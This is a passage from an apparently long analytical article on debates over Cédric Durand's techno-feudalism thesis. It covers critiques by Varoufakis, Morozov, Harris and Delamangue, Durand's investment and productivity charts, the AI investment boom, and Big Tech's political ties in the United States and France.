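In a 2026 essay, *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*, Varoufakis argues that monopoly isn't enough to make an economy technofeudal, because rent has always been part of capitalism and big companies already drew part of their income from monopoly rents in the early twentieth century. He also rejects the idea that data is a new kind of land. By this reasoning, Durand's four rents would describe a later stage of monopoly capitalism. The two also disagree about investment. Durand's thesis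 depends on a general retreat from production, while Varoufakis says that Big Tech's wealth comes from gigantic investments and that capital is "more dominant than ever".

Varoufakis is closer to Durand on Google. Like Durand, he denies that a search result is a commodity, because Google does not produce it for sale. But he points out that commercial radio and television also gave away programmes and sold the audience's attention. He sees something new in machines such as Amazon's Alexa, which learn about each user, win the user's trust and then steer purchases, with Amazon keeping up to 40 per cent of the price. Durand's chapter on digital domination discusses some of this too, but his economic argument is mainly about who controls information in a chain of production.

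Dean is further from Durand. She is interested in the decay of common law and shared meaning as well as economics, whereas Durand emphasises that production is becoming more collective. She writes that people under neofeudalism "pay a fee to access a market where we can sell ourselves". This would describe Uber's drivers well, but Hochuli's migrants also pay such fees, and they work for capitalist employers. Dean also thinks a return to industry would be too damaging to the environment. She looks to teachers, nurses and other service workers to lead the opposition, while Durand places his hopes in the planning that large companies already do.

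### How far the mainstream press noticed

English-language coverage of Durand's book began with the French edition. Three months after it appeared, Asia Times' *No escape from our techno-feudal world* (2020) praised the book as a "crucial, global public service". It also credited Durand with the phrase "Californian ideology", which Barbrook and Cameron coined.

The best-known American article about Durand is Malcolm Harris's *What Is Technofeudalism?*, which New York Magazine's Intelligencer published on 28 October 2022, almost two years before the translation. Harris asks whether capitalism could be ending and answers, "I don't think so." Verso's endorsement from the article joins two descriptive sentences with an ellipsis that omits this answer. The University of Maryland's notice about the article, *How Digital Power Structures Are Reshaping Society*, also misses this answer and reports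 that Harris thinks Big Tech has created a new feudal system.

Harris accuses the theorists of believing the industry's boasts. If Facebook were so powerful, he asks, why was it struggling to find users for its metaverse, and why had it lost 40 per cent of its market value in eight months? He describes it as an advertising business that makes pennies from people's spare moments. The charge fits Durand's passages on algorithmic control better than his first chapter, which is about promises Silicon Valley failed to keep. A falling share price is also stronger evidence of investors' doubts than of users' and advertisers' ability to leave. Harris is more persuasive when he points out that most people still have to find work to live, whatever Facebook knows about them.

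Varoufakis got more attention from general reviewers than Durand did. In its review of his book, Kirkus Reviews credited him with a talent for turning economics into leftist bumper stickers. Leif Weatherby's long review for The Washington Post, *It's hard to read this book and deny its power* (2024), did not mention Durand. Varoufakis used that heading when he reposted the review, but Weatherby was not convinced either. Varoufakis wrote the book as a conversation with his late father, who keeps asking whether all this isn't simply more capitalism, and Weatherby tended to agree with the father.

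Searches found no review of Durand's English edition in Kirkus, an academic journal or Publishers Weekly, which had reviewed *Fictitious Capital*. General searches by title found none in the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Times Literary Supplement or the London Review of Books, though they could have missed one. Scholars had reviewed the earlier editions. In 2021 Sterenn Lebayle and Nicolas Pinsard argued in a French journal, much as Morozov did later, that capitalism and its imperialist tendencies could explain the digital economy. Darcillon's 2023 review of the French edition, which appeared in English translation, was more sympathetic. Brenner had argued that feudalism's crisis arose partly because medieval lords took so much from their peasants that little remained to improve the land. Darcillon asked whether techno-feudalism could last or would run into a similar crisis, a question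 that Durand does not raise directly.

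## Do the AI boom and Big Tech's ties to government support the thesis?

In August 2025 Morozov extended his case against Durand to the AI boom in an article for the French monthly Le Monde diplomatique, *What the techno-feudalism prophets get wrong*. By Durand's summary, Morozov pointed out that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure that year and were fighting price wars over AI services. On this view they must invest to survive, like other capitalist firms, and their income comes from selling other companies the digital machinery they need rather than from tribute. A cloud service, which rents out computing power over the internet, is as much a production good as the industrial equipment Siemens sells.

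Durand accepts these facts but thinks they prove little. He replies that feudal lords also competed, and spent heavily on fortifications, wars and feasts. He regards data centres, satellite networks and cloud marketplaces as equipment for capture, because most of the data ends up there and much of the economy is coordinated through them. In the interview *La hipótesis tecnofeudal* (Nueva Sociedad, 2025), he calls them means of coordination, as distinct from traditional means of production. They include algorithms and technical skills as well as cables and buildings. Productive companies and even governments depend on access to them, and very few firms own them.

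An engineering firm that rents computing power from a data centre to design a turbine gets something useful for its money, but it may also find it slow and expensive to move its files to another provider. Whether the provider is a supplier or a predator depends largely on how far it can raise its price above its costs, and for how long. Price wars suggest that customers are keeping a good part of the benefit. Durand mentions these price wars but doesn't address what they imply for his argument.

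Durand quotes the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel, who wrote in the early 1970s of a "constant hunt for 'technological rents'" that firms can win only by innovating continuously. His best answer, which follows Marx, is that this kind of competition will end in monopoly. A price war could help bring that about if only the richest companies can afford to lose money for years.

The AI race gives some support to both Durand, who would expect Google's strength as an established company, and Morozov, who would expect OpenAI's shrinking lead. To show the value of Google's reach, Durand quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind on the advantage of connecting with consumers and companies "at that scale". The quotation comes from a November 2025 Financial Times article headlined "OpenAI's lead under pressure as rivals start to close the gap". Durand had made the same argument without the quotation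 in *Où le numérique nous emmène-t-il ?*, the French version published that October.

Anthropic, which is younger than either, rose even faster. Investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at about $965 billion by mid-2026, when its annual recurring revenue had reached $47 billion. This growth shows that the market is not closed to newcomers, but they do need the older companies. In 2023 Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI.

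The boom also changes which assets matter. Much of Durand's book is about intangible assets, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation* points out that AI depends on huge amounts of physical capital, including data centres, chip factories and dedicated energy systems. Every answer a model gives uses chips and electricity, so costs rise with use. This weakens the differential rent in Durand's third chapter, which relies on the designer's costs hardly growing with sales. The need for physical capital strengthens his case for natural monopoly, because few companies can afford the facilities. But it also means that more of the companies' power comes from owning expensive equipment that others need for their work, which is a long-established form of capitalist power.

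### What Durand's two charts measure

Durand's main argument is that Morozov looks at the technology companies and misses what is happening to everyone else. He supports it with two charts.

The first shows private net investment in the euro area, Britain and the United States from 1995 to 2024, using data from the European Commission's AMECO database. Net investment is what the private sector spends on fixed capital, such as buildings, machines and software, minus the value its existing capital loses through wear and ageing, so it shows how fast the capital stock is growing. It collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis and had not recovered by 2024, although Big Tech was investing heavily for most of that time.

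The second chart uses OECD data to show the trend in the growth of labour productivity, or output per hour worked, from 1996 to 2024. A falling line means that output per hour grew more slowly, not that it fell.

Durand connects the charts to Big Tech through what he calls a digital tribute, the payments other companies have to make for digital services. The tribute reduces the profit those companies can expect from new projects, so they invest less, productivity grows more slowly and stagnation spreads. Big Tech can therefore spend record sums while investment in the economy as a whole declines. Durand admits that he is putting this "too summarily", and that inequality, finance, international competition, and monetary and fiscal policy also matter. He still thinks the two trends "are enough to invalidate Morozov's thesis".

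The charts don't settle the question, mainly because they show only the last steps of Durand's argument. They don't measure how much other companies pay Big Tech or whether the payments hold back those companies' investment. Durand doesn't compare industries, which would test his claim directly. If he is right, the industries that spend the most on cloud services, online advertising and marketplace fees should have cut investment the most, after allowing for demand and credit.

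The timing of the productivity slowdown is also a problem for Durand's thesis. By his own account it began in the mid-1990s, when Amazon was a new online bookshop and neither Google nor Facebook existed. The platforms could have made it worse later, but something else must have started it. The fall in investment fits his thesis better in one respect, because it continued while the platforms grew. But it began with a banking crisis, which suggests that it was set off by banks, the subject of his previous book, rather than by platforms.

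Net investment can also fall without any retreat from production. Suppose a company buys $100 billion of servers at the start of every year, and each server lasts five years. In the first year the servers lose $20 billion in value, so net investment is $80 billion. By the fifth year the company has five sets of servers, which together lose $100 billion a year, so net investment is zero even though the company is spending as much as before. Computers and software wear out or go out of date much sooner than factory buildings, so an economy that shifts from buildings to computers and software has to spend more to keep its capital stock from shrinking. This may explain some of the decline in Durand's first chart.

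Both series end in 2024, so neither includes any of the $320 billion planned for 2025, which is roughly 1 per cent of American GDP and large enough to affect the national figures. If total investment rises because of it, Durand won't necessarily be wrong, since he claims that investment elsewhere suffers. Testing that claim would require figures for private investment without the data centres. Productivity is the better test, because it will be hard to describe what firms pay for AI services as tribute if they start producing noticeably more per hour. Durand's account will look much stronger than it does now if Big Tech's revenue keeps rising and its customers' productivity does not.

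Even a clear link between Big Tech and stagnation would not show that capitalism was ending, since capitalist economies have stagnated before, most obviously in the 1930s. Durand's charts are evidence against the optimistic idea that the AI race is "capitalism doing what capitalism does best", a phrase he takes from Morozov. But Morozov's main claim is about what kind of firms the Big Tech companies are, and a fully capitalist firm can still harm the economy around it.

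Durand comes close to agreeing. He writes in the reply that capitalist dynamics are not about to disappear and that something new will come from their "full accomplishment". He calls the question of a return to the Middle Ages absurd. He also allows that people may dislike the comparison with feudalism and propose better concepts, a much weaker position than the one on his book's cover.

### Who is in charge in Washington?

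In Durand's view, the feudal element that remains is the second half of Bois's definition, the levy a lord could take because he had political power. Durand has much more material on this than he had in 2020. In an article for New Left Review in early 2025, he argued that public institutions were losing the ability to organise society and that the task was falling to Big Tech. He wrote that public debate was dissolving into online networks, monetary power was shifting to cryptocurrencies, and AI was taking over what Marx called the "general intellect", the knowledge that a society holds in common.

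*Mélenchon and Technofeudalism* (Delamangue, 2026) quotes a very similar passage from page 204 of Verso's 2025 edition, so the paperback's epilogue probably grew out of this article.

By the end of the year, Durand cited several examples from the United States. Elon Musk's allies had entered federal agencies through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), and the data company Palantir was winning more and more government contracts. Durand thinks this is bringing government and private data together under the companies' control. The army had also made executives from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI senior officers without requiring them to give up their business interests.

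Durand considers money the most significant case. The Trump administration was encouraging stablecoins, privately issued digital tokens whose value is tied to an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. He reports that Amazon, Walmart, Facebook and X were planning currencies of their own. He can easily imagine people switching to them because these companies have so many customers, and central banks would then lose control of the financial system.

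All this shows that technology companies have become unusually close to the American government, but it is weaker evidence that they command it. In both New York Times headlines that Durand cites on government data, Trump is the one acting. He "taps" Palantir for the job and "wants to merge" the records. An army officer with a glaring conflict of interest still takes orders. The company currencies were still plans. Tokens tied to the dollar also depend on the dollar, and their issuers usually hold American government debt to back them, so stablecoins could strengthen Washington while weakening central banks in other countries.

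Jacobin published a discussion between Durand and Morozov in November 2025, chaired by Susan Watkins, the editor of the New Left Review. The magazine's introduction describes a reading of Trump's inauguration opposite to Durand's. On this reading, the Republican Party had tamed the billionaires, who came to offer tribute rather than demand favours. This picture is also feudal, but with the president as the lord. The same reading held that Big Tech and the crypto industry were helping to shore up American power.

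China is also a difficulty for the thesis. Durand's clearest example of merged economic and political power in the book was Chinese. But in his reply to Morozov, he says China is on a different path because the Communist Party has kept control of the technology sector, and he concludes that technology alone does not produce techno-feudalism. This is sensible, but it limits the thesis to the United States and the countries that depend on its companies. In 2022 he had made the thesis depend on a change in production across the world economy, but he now treats the largest manufacturing country as an exception.

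Delamangue, who writes for a French journal linked to the far-left party Révolution Permanente, argues that companies had political power long before Big Tech. In July 1960, eleven days after the Belgian Congo became independent, its mining province of Katanga seceded. The Belgian company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga financed the secessionist government, handed it mining taxes and paid mercenaries to defend the old order. Nothing on Durand's list comes close to this, yet Delamangue considers it plain imperialism, not feudalism.

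Delamangue then sets a stricter condition for a new mode of production. The exploitation itself would have to be political and economic at once, as it was when a lord used his authority over his serfs to take what they grew. None of Durand's American examples meets this condition. Amazon may have great influence in Washington, but it still gets warehouse workers by paying wages. Company money could come closer if workers had to accept it as pay and could spend it only with the company, but Durand does not claim that anyone has proposed this.

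Delamangue adds that monopolies depend on governments. A patent has value only while a state protects it, and the French national railway lost its monopoly when the authorities let competitors in. The railway is a good example against the idea that governments are vassals, although France can open its own railway to competitors more easily than it can open Google to them.

In Smyrnaios (2026), in *Beyond techno-feudalism*, the better name for all this is "digital imperialism". Nikos Smyrnaios agrees with Durand about most of the facts, including weak productive investment since 2008, the growth of rent and the closer ties between companies and governments. He also considers Durand's version of the thesis more rigorous than Varoufakis's. But he thinks techno-feudalism treats separately, or leaves out, five things that belong together:

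- the tendency of capital towards monopoly
- the rise of a new oligarchy among its owners
- the state's own part in the digital economy, including the military's
- rivalry between capitalist powers
- the platforms' control of public debate

He takes the idea from Herbert Schiller, who argued in the late 1960s that the media and information industries were the economic core of American imperialism and its main instrument for expanding abroad. Smyrnaios thinks imperialism is always present and becomes acute from time to time, rather than being capitalism's last stage. AI serves it by making industry and armies more efficient and by shaping what people read and believe.

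This account fits the political evidence better than techno-feudalism does. Palantir's contracts, the new army officers and the dollar stablecoins all make sense if companies and the American state are strengthening each other against foreign rivals, and China then becomes a competitor rather than an exception. The account explains less about how a company such as Walmart or Uber gets its income from people it does not employ, which is the question Durand's book answers best. Because it has five dimensions, it is also at least as hard to disprove as Durand's hypothesis.

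### Capitalism or Big Tech?

In France the dispute is also about what the left should do. In October 2025 the philosopher and economist Frédéric Lordon published an essay asking whether La France insoumise, the country's main radical left party, was really anticapitalist. Novak (2026) reports that he answered not yet, and perhaps not seriously. According to the introduction to Durand's reply, Lordon feared that talk of techno-feudalism would lead people to oppose one form of capitalism and avoid the necessary break with capitalism itself.

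Durand is an obvious target for this criticism. He holds the chair in economics at the party's think tank, the Institut La Boétie, and its founder, Jean-Luc Mélenchon, has called him one of the movement's key intellectual references. Mélenchon has a similar theory, which he calls tributary capitalism. He argues that people depend on networks such as electricity, transport and the internet, and pay the oligarchs who own them for access.

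Durand says this kind of objection is valid but carries little weight compared with the danger Big Tech poses. He argues that Big Tech is destroying the state's ability to administer, and that unless someone stops it soon, political institutions will be irrelevant and the anticapitalist left will have no strategies left to choose from. He concludes that nothing else can be done until Big Tech's hold is broken. This argument is serious, but it does not depend on the feudalism thesis. A socialist who thinks Amazon is an ordinary capitalist firm could still want to keep it from taking over state functions such as tax collection.

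How the opposing sides are defined affects political strategy, however. Near the end of the 2025 edition, in passages that Delamangue quotes, Durand calls for an "anti-techno-feudal front" that includes "fractions of capital at loggerheads with Big Tech". The front would combine protection for domestic digital industries with technological cooperation between countries. Mélenchon wants a non-aligned movement for the digital age, following the example of the former colonies that met at Bandung in 1955.

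Delamangue objects that an alliance of everyone who depends on platforms has to include employers, who will not support a move against capitalism once Big Tech is beaten. Delamangue asks whether Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, is now supposed to be on the workers' side. Delamangue also concludes that the left cannot simply take over the capitalist state and use it, citing the theorist Claus Offe's 1974 argument that this state is biased towards protecting accumulation.

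Wage earners made up about 70 per cent of the French workforce in 1960 and about 88 per cent in the early 2020s, so Delamangue sees no reason to look for a broader group than workers. The figures support the view that France is still capitalist, but they do not show that its wage earners would rather fight their employers than Google. Durand could reply that a front against Big Tech is more likely to win something.

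Durand develops the programme in *Beyond Techno-Feudalism: The Path to Cyber-Ecosocialism*, which Polity published in October 2026. It grew out of lectures at the Institut La Boétie and seems to be the English version of his short 2025 French book, *Faut-il se passer du numérique pour sauver la planète ?* In that book, Durand proposes that if governments cannot nationalise Big Tech, they should at least have representatives on its boards. Delamangue sees this as more evidence of compromise with capital. The proposal would also be a modest response to companies that, on Durand's account, are about to make governments irrelevant.

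Polity's description, given in INDEP's *New Book by Cédric Durand on Cyber-Ecosocialism and Ecological Planning* (2026), calls the tech billionaires "the idols and the main backers of the far right", but Durand would still keep their technology.

Williams (2026), in *Book review*, says this includes AI, which Durand would use more selectively and for social and environmental goals. The method is planning, which means choosing a goal and then organising the means to reach it. Williams prefers this to letting rich people fund large companies' fight for dominance, and accepts Durand's warning that time is short because of the company currencies. But the last part of the book defends the idea of techno-feudalism again, and Williams found little detail in it about what a cyber-ecosocialist future might look like.
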